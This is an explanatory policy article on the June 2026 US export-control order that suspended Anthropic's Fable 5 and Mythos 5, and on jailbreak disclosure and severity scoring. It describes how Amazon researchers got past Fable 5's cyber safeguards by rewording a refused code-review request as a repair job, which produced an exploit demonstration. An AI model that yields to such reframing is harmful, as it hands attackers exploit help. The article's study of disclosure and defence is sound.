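# Export controls on access to frontier AI models: the kill-switch critique and the alternatives

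## The June 2026 shutdown and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two AI models already on the market, the first time it had used export-control law this way. The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier by Anthropic, a San Francisco company that competes with OpenAI and Google. Export controls are government rules on which goods and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The US had applied them to AI for years, but almost entirely to the chips that models run on.

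Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce sent the letter privately, but reporters soon saw copies. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a license before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Reuters, which also saw the letter, reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

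Formally, this was a license requirement, not a ban, and Lutnick explained in the letter how to apply. But Anthropic had no license that Friday evening, so it had to stop providing the access the requirement covered. The wording applied to places as well as people. Read literally, it required Anthropic to have a license to serve an American customer in Paris or a French customer in Chicago, and to give access to any of its own engineers who counted as foreign.

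Anthropic could not cut off access only for the people the order covered. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). People sign up for such a service with an email address and a form that does not ask for their citizenship, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* discusses at more length. So by midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while keeping its other models available.

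The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

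Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. They were still in court over that label when the letter arrived. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that some observers wondered whether the government had singled Anthropic out. The dispute helps explain why, though it isn't evidence about the models.

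### Calendar of the case

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.
- **12 June:** Commerce imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- **26 June:** Commerce lets Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US institutions, by the count in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).
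- **30 June:** Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models, as told in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access.

### Weights and hosted access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning that their general capability was at or near the highest level when they came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains what such a model consists of, which matters for controlling it. Developers first write the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. At that stage the outputs are mostly meaningless. The developers then feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. Architectures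 are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so most of the value is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, and a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in an instant.

Anthropic's customers never hold the weights of these models. Customers and other companies' software send requests to servers run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, where the model computes an answer and returns it. Software does this through an application programming interface (API). This arrangement, called hosted access, made the shutdown possible because the provider can end access by refusing new requests. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, post the weights for download, and downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer or its government later decides.

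Controls on weights and controls on hosted access affect different people. According to Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a rule about weights would not affect Anthropic's ordinary users, because the weights never leave the servers. It would restrict employees who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some of the researchers the company would need to fix whatever the government was worried about. Anthropic understood the June order to cover any foreign access to the running models, which is far broader.

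### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic uses several at once because it expects each to fail sometimes, an approach called defense in depth. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also reviews usage records for patterns of misuse, for which it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. During conversations, it runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous.

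Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this over-blocking the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so the model refuses some reasonable questions from people with honest purposes.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards, often just an unusual way of putting the request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune, which means that "somebody jailbroke it" tells an official rather little. The useful thing to know is how much came loose. Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

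- A **minor** jailbreak gets only as far as the safety margin, so what the user obtains is very unlikely to be harmful.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior and nothing more.
- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

This scale comes from Anthropic, an interested party. The company published it in this form on 30 June, as the dispute ended, and in the same post put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the mildest class. But the industry had no agreed scale to use instead, and Anthropic's argument had distinguished narrow from universal jailbreaks since the first evening.

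Developers have testers attack a model to find jailbreaks before anyone else does, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body), several private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's launch post also said that UK AISI had made progress towards one within a brief first testing window, but the statement of 12 June omits this.

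### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives them different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. Early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions, and Anthropic wrote that Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

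Mythos 5 comes without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic first gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program it had begun in April for a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Members use the model to find holes in their code before attackers do. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

Given those facts, the government's alarm is understandable, because a stranger who got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards would in effect have Mythos. Anthropic's reply is understandable too, since getting past a small part of the safeguards would unlock only a small part of Mythos's abilities, possibly one that other companies' models already offer. But a jailbreak of Fable does not by itself explain the restriction on Mythos, whose users had no cyber safeguards to defeat. That restriction seems to have come from worry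 about the users. Semafor reported US concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

### Exports, licenses and what they had covered

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules it applies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export and treat it as an export to that person's home country. For example, a San Francisco firm that shows a controlled design to a German engineer in its office has exported the design to Germany. A letter about exports could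 therefore apply inside Anthropic's own offices.

BIS normally sets export controls by public rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter was one of these, and questions whether answering a customer over the internet is an export at all.

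Until that Friday the controls had mostly covered hardware. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and a year later it extended the restrictions to more countries. Just Security notes that BIS had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly for the same kind of goods. BIS had regulated model weights only once, in the diffusion rule of January 2025, the source of the official explanation of weights above. The rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, exempted open-weight models, and put "no new restrictions" on use through apps and APIs. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced the rule's rescission and told its enforcement staff not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial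 Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A year later, Commerce told Congress's audit office, the GAO, that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The United States therefore still had a control on weights, but nobody enforced it. BIS was also loosening its controls on chips. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to judge them case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

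### The critique, the worry and the questions

The kill-switch critique, named after Rozenshtein's title, is that the government can turn off a deployed model without a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision or an independent check. A person can hold this view and still think the model is dangerous, as Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, does in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

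Lutnick wrote in his letter that he worried military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Presidential adviser David Sacks tied the order to the jailbreak and said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

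Anthropic's side denies that refusal, and much else about the case is disputed, but the questions it raised are fairly clear. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA (2026), asked who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence, and through what process. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what criteria would end the license requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An official who wants to restrict a model, by this route or any other, has to answer roughly the following questions.

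1. How serious is the flaw, and has anyone checked it besides the people who reported it and the company that has to answer for it?
2. Which legal power reaches a model that customers query but never receive?
3. Can the provider tell the people whom the order covers from everyone else, and how much of the danger remains if other models can do the same things?
4. What are the criteria, who hears an objection, and what would end the restriction?
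5. Could the government get what it wants by agreement, as it did that same month when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved?
6. Should the law oblige developers to submit a model for testing before release, while nobody yet depends on it?
7. Could the provider stop the dangerous uses and leave the rest alone, by means of classifiers, identity checks, tiers of access, monitoring and account bans?
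8. If the government ought to have a power to block models, what must Congress write into the statute?
9. Which instrument fits which danger, given that a thief with the weights and a stranger with a jailbreak are different problems?

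## Reporting a jailbreak and judging how serious it is

The finding behind the June order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's closest partners. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon also sells Anthropic computing power, builds its own AI models, and was one of the dozen launch partners in Project Glasswing.

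When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Amazon researchers stress-tested it, found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards and wrote up what they had done. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and none of this was unusual.

### From Amazon to the Treasury

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to White House officials about another matter. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he raised the finding on the call, that the officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks might damage the financial system. Jassy reportedly also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

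That makes the warning sound almost accidental, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes it sound more deliberate. Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios doesn't name the five or say what they had found. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at "several other companies" also jailbroke the model, and CyberScoop mentions a claim by another cybersecurity researcher. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. These accounts could all be true if the other companies were mostly passing on their worries about what Amazon had found. If they had separate findings, the government knew more than Anthropic did, and the later argument over Amazon's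 report covers only part of the evidence.

The accounts of Friday are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another source, familiar with Anthropic, told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw exporting Fable as a threat. The 1 pm call may have followed a morning of negotiation, or it may have been the first warning. If it was the first warning, Anthropic had 90 minutes to assess a danger that nobody had described to it. Lutnick's letter followed late that afternoon. President Trump had signed off on the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the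 Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, after Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. A jailbreak finding will probably get less scrutiny when part of the government already wants to act.

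### Did Anthropic refuse?

The next day, David Sacks wrote on X that "Dario refused" (quoted in the Miami Herald). He described the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein). Tom's Hardware reports that he also said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

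According to the Anthropic source, Amodei and his colleagues told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems. These are arguments for leaving the model up, so an official who had asked for action could fairly take them as a refusal, even if nobody at Anthropic said no.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had the option of fixing the models. Sacks says Amodei could either fix them or withdraw them, while the Anthropic source recalls only a demand to take both down. The option would have been of little use with 90 minutes to decide, because the eventual fix required training a new classifier.

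Anthropic complained that evening that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. In the same statement, Anthropic said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. But the government had not confirmed in writing which finding it was acting on, so Anthropic had to guess which claim to rebut.

### How security researchers report a software flaw

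Software companies have had this kind of quarrel for decades, and they have a routine for it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, with agreed times for the fix and for publication. There are international standards for it, and most cases go roughly like this:

1. **Report.** The finder writes privately to the vendor, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the flaw. A well-run vendor acknowledges the report within a few working days.
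2. **Triage.** The vendor repeats the test and rates the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.
3. **Deadline.** Finder and vendor settle on a publication date. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative allows 120.
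4. **Repair.** The vendor writes and tests a patch. If other companies' products have the same flaw, they join in under the same secrecy.
5. **Publication.** The vendor releases the patch and an advisory, and the flaw gets a public catalogue number, its CVE. When a vendor patches in time, Project Zero holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the update.

Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline from 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the finder and the vendor can't agree, either can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has no product to defend.

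Amazon took the first step, and its chief executive was discussing the finding with the White House no more than two days after launch, with no agreed deadline. That is very fast by the standards of software security, but some of the reasons for long deadlines don't apply to a hosted model. Anthropic can change a classifier on its own servers, and the change reaches every user without anyone installing anything. A sensible deadline for jailbreaks might therefore be days rather than months.

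A jailbreak is worse suited to the routine in other ways. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw for good, whereas a model's developer can block one wording of a jailbreak while similar wordings still work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. Anyone who tells a developer to fix a jailbreak therefore also needs to say how much fixing is enough. According to press accounts described by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

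### When export rules caught the reporting itself

Export controls have conflicted with vulnerability disclosure before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that keeps common control lists for arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists. Its members were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. But the new entries also covered the technology for developing such software, and a researcher who explains to a foreign colleague how an attack works is arguably transferring that technology. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who later served on the US delegation that renegotiated the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the language inadvertently brought vulnerability disclosure and incident response under export control.

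BIS proposed an American version in 2015, but security companies objected so strongly that the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Researchers in countries that had already adopted the first text remained bound by it. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the licensing problems. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS wrote the exemptions into the EAR in October 2021, and they took effect the following March, more than eight years after the members agreed to the flawed first text.

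The disclosure exemption depends on purpose and recipient. It covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, and analyzing it with them to resolve it. A similar exemption would have been useful in June, because Lutnick's letter, as worded, required a license before any foreign researcher could run Fable 5 to repeat Amazon's test. That included researchers at UK AISI, which had helped test the model before launch.

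### What the Amazon report showed

Few people outside the companies and the government have read Amazon's report. Moussouris is one of them. She runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organizations handle vulnerability reports, and she started Microsoft's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic asked her to review the report (Fortune, 2026). She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

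By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable refused. They then reframed the request as an ordinary repair job, and Fable complied. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, which she doesn't mention. She and Anthropic may be describing much the same thing, because programmers often prove that a patch works by writing a test that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new, and the part that triggers the flaw is a small exploit.

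Moussouris thinks none of this should have led to an export control. She argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model that can't find a bug, fix it and test the fix is of little use to people who protect systems. She doesn't consider it a guardrail bypass. She told Axios that the order was "way out of line" with what the researchers had written. She and other security professionals also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. She says the other signers hadn't read the report, so the letter is evidence of what they think of the policy but offers little evidence about the finding.

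Her opinion deserves weight because she knows the field and had seen the document, but it has two problems. First, Fable refused one request and then granted nearly the same request in other words, which is a bypass by any ordinary definition, including Anthropic's. Second, an attacker can also make a request that looks defensive. Anthropic points out in its early July guide to Fable's safeguards that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a patch to the vulnerability it fixes.

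She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without weakening the model for defense. She was about half right. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. She took those false alarms as confirmation of her prediction in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

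### Anthropic's replication

Over the following two weeks Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Anthropic reports that many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, among them its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For the single exploit demonstration it lists eight models, and all eight produced it:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
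- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- **Moonshot:** Kimi K2.7

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. If Haiku can do the same thing, the demonstration is not evidence of a new kind of danger, and an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could quickly get the same help elsewhere. This is the best evidence on Anthropic's side, and it counters the claim that the output Amazon obtained was a cyber weapon.

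Amazon's tests don't show how far the bypass could have gone. The test code contained known flaws and planted ones, and Anthropic described the known ones it had seen as minor and relatively simple. Finding flaws that less capable models can also find doesn't show whether the rewording exposed Mythos-level ability. Testing that would require trying the rewording on code with flaws that only Mythos can find, and seeing whether Fable found them. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is accurate about Amazon's tests. But it describes no experiment on whether the technique could have exposed them, which is what an official would most want to know.

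Anthropic also has the most to gain from the result. It lists which models succeeded but not the number of attempts or the success rates, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without Amazon's report. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon found the same behavior in every frontier model it tested, including its own. If that's right, it is stronger evidence than Anthropic's runs because it comes from the company that reported the problem. Anthropic doesn't mention this finding, though it says Amazon helped review the evidence.

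Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it covers the safeguards in general, not the comparison with other models or the severity of Amazon's finding. Some later coverage overstated this. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic never claimed that it had, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't say what the analysis had found about the jailbreak.

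At the end of July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers, independently measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. FAR.AI tested Fable after the repair, so the result can't establish how the June version would have done. But it suggests that an official who ranked models by how easily a stranger could misuse them would not have put Anthropic's first.

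### A scale for severity

In the post of 30 June that set out its three classes of jailbreak, Anthropic also proposed scoring individual jailbreaks on four criteria, and a few days later Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. A judge scores the finding on these axes:

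- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert or help that significantly speeds up experts. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort it.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
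- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the recipe to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks, and so does one so obvious that it might as well be public. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

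The judge adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The judge may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself (such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software) or a weakness that nobody can mitigate soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and left a large part of the internet open to attack. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have scored high on capability gain, but one that finds it today scores 0 because every scanner now detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the examples at the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior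 across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Scoring two cases

The scale is easiest to judge by applying it to two cases, the Amazon finding and a hypothetical one. In the hypothetical case, a contractor spends two months writing a preamble that makes Fable 5 answer any cybersecurity request as Mythos would. The preamble works on the first or second try, and the contractor reports it privately to Anthropic.

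| Criterion | Amazon finding, lenient judge | Amazon finding, strict judge | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models do the same | 1 or 2: nobody tried it on harder flaws | 4: expert-level attack work |
| Breadth | – | Middling: several flaws, one kind of task | Top: any cyber task |
| Ease of weaponization | – | Middling: plain wording, then manual steps | Top: almost no effort |
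| Discoverability | – | High: any programmer might type it | 0 while secret, top once public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or above | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 while secret, CJS-4 once public |

The lenient judge's score fits the wording of the draft better, because Anthropic wants capability gain measured by what a successful jailbreak delivers. The strict judge could reply that Amazon's researchers had only a few days and used easy material, so nobody knows enough to justify a 0. The judges differ by one point on one axis, but a 0 ends the scoring, so that point decides whether the other three axes count. For a finding like Amazon's, which is easy to use and easy to discover by chance, those axes would add a good deal to the score.

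Anthropic filed the whole finding, including the exploit demonstration, under its safety margin. In its July guide, however, Anthropic lists exploit development under "high-risk dual use", among the things Fable is supposed to block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One trivial exploit for a known flaw is a weak example of that category, but someone judging it by Anthropic's own list would not necessarily put it in the mildest class.

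Nobody would doubt that the invented jailbreak is serious, but people would disagree about how urgent it is. Its discoverability is 0 as long as the contractor stays quiet, and rises to the top of the scale as soon as someone posts the preamble. Anthropic and a government official might reasonably differ on how long to rely on the contractor's silence. The official could use the discretion to raise the level immediately, and probably should. Amazon's technique similarly began as a confidential finding, but newspapers were printing the wording by the following week, largely because people were arguing about how harmless it was.

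The relative baseline is the part of the scale a government has most reason to question. If every developer's model will help with some dangerous task, any jailbreak that unlocks the task in one more model correctly scores 0, even though the danger to the public may still be large. The relative measure is the right one for deciding whether to restrict one company's model, since the restriction removes only what that model adds. It would be a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is safe enough.

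### Rival scales and who should keep them

The newest proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum's CVSS-style system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to the first three of Anthropic's criteria.

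CNAS had proposed a different set of axes four days before Anthropic's, with the government as the judge. They are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method). Depth, which has no counterpart among Anthropic's axes, is whether a jailbreak survives only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. It is a useful addition because much of the worry about Mythos concerns attacks it could run with little help. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, says UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. A judge using the CJS scale would have to count that progress under breadth or ease.

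Others measure different things. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing a scoring system for all kinds of AI vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The bug-bounty program 0DIN scores jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10, as its *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains. FAR.AI's measure, the dollar cost to the attacker, is easy for anyone to understand, but it doesn't measure what the attacker gets for the money.

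The history of CVSS suggests some caution about all of them. US agencies set their patching deadlines by CVSS scores for years, until the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced this with a decision procedure, as Resilient Cyber explains. A CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. Similarly, a jailbreak matters less in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber also objects to developers maintaining the scale by which others judge their models, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP do it. Its writer discloses having helped found the OWASP project, but the objection still holds. Nobody may lower a CJS score, but a company that scores its own model also decides whether capability gain is 0.

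### Where a finder can now report

A jailbreak report has to reach someone who will act on it before any severity scale matters. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both run bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave knows people at most of the big developers, but he still finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

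Since 30 June, researchers have been able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs for many firms. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. These are improvements, especially the round-the-clock monitoring, given how the June dispute began. But Anthropic still confirms the severity itself, and it sets no deadline for jailbreaks below the most severe class.

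The federal government also has a channel, an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the president called for in the executive order of 2 June. Anthropic has agreed to take part. According to Moussouris, the White House had launched it by mid-July as Gold Eagle, to coordinate scanning, validate findings and prioritize repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It is mostly for flaws that models find in other people's software, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in the model itself. If Amazon made the same discovery again, the clearinghouse could deal with the bugs in the test code, but nothing in Moussouris's description suggests it would judge the bypass.

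CNAS proposes a body through which CAISI and the NSA would jointly receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, assess the risk, inform the rest of the government and decide when it was safe to publish. No account of 11 and 12 June describes a government laboratory doing any of this before the letter went out. Kessler later told Congress that BIS had evaluated the risks itself, but a company would need to see that evaluation to contest it.

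### When the reporter has a stake

Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor but might gain from one as a rival developer. As a large cloud provider, it also had customers to protect from attacks. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of these discussions. It's unclear whether Jassy expected anything like an export control to follow.

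Officials should still take reports from rivals seriously, because rivals have the skill, computing power and motive to look hard, and a jailbreak that works is real whoever found it. But a company's motive can also affect which model it tests, how it describes the result and whom it contacts first. In software security, others can check a finding by repeating the test, and coordinators can step in when the finder and vendor disagree. There was no coordinator for jailbreaks in June. The problem is worse because the five companies are unnamed, so nobody outside the government can tell what they had found or what they stood to gain.

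The CNAS process would partly fill the gap, but it has no step for the reporter's interests. It would help to require a company that reports a competitor's model, or one it has invested in, to declare its stake in writing, give the developer and the government the same evidence at the same time, and run the test on its own models before calling anyone. If Amazon's models behave as Resilient Cyber reports, Bessent could have learned this from such a test on the Thursday.

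## Finding a legal power that reaches use of a hosted model

To restrict a model, Commerce needed legal authority as well as evidence that the model was dangerous, and Congress had never passed a law about who may use an AI model. Lutnick relied on export controls, which Congress and BIS developed for things that leave the country or are transferred to foreigners, such as chips, machine tools, blueprints and source code. Fable 5 stayed on its servers, so the legality of the June order depends largely on whether someone who sends a prompt to those servers and reads the reply has received an export.

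### How an "is informed" letter works

An exporter normally works out for itself whether it needs a license. It finds its product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List, if the product is listed, and checks that entry against the destination. It then has to consider Part 744 of the EAR, which covers dangerous uses and users. Some of these rules apply to almost any product, listed or not, but generally only if the exporter knows about the dangerous use or is aware of a high probability of it. For example, a company hasn't broken the rule against supplying Russian military intelligence if it sells an ordinary server to a dealer in Dubai and has no reason to suspect who the real buyer is.

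In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that particular exports need a license because of a risk BIS has identified. The requirement applies from then on, regardless of what the company itself knows. BIS lists nine provisions in Part 744 that allow such notices, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to certain cameras. If goods are already on their way when the notice arrives, the company has to stop them until it gets a license.

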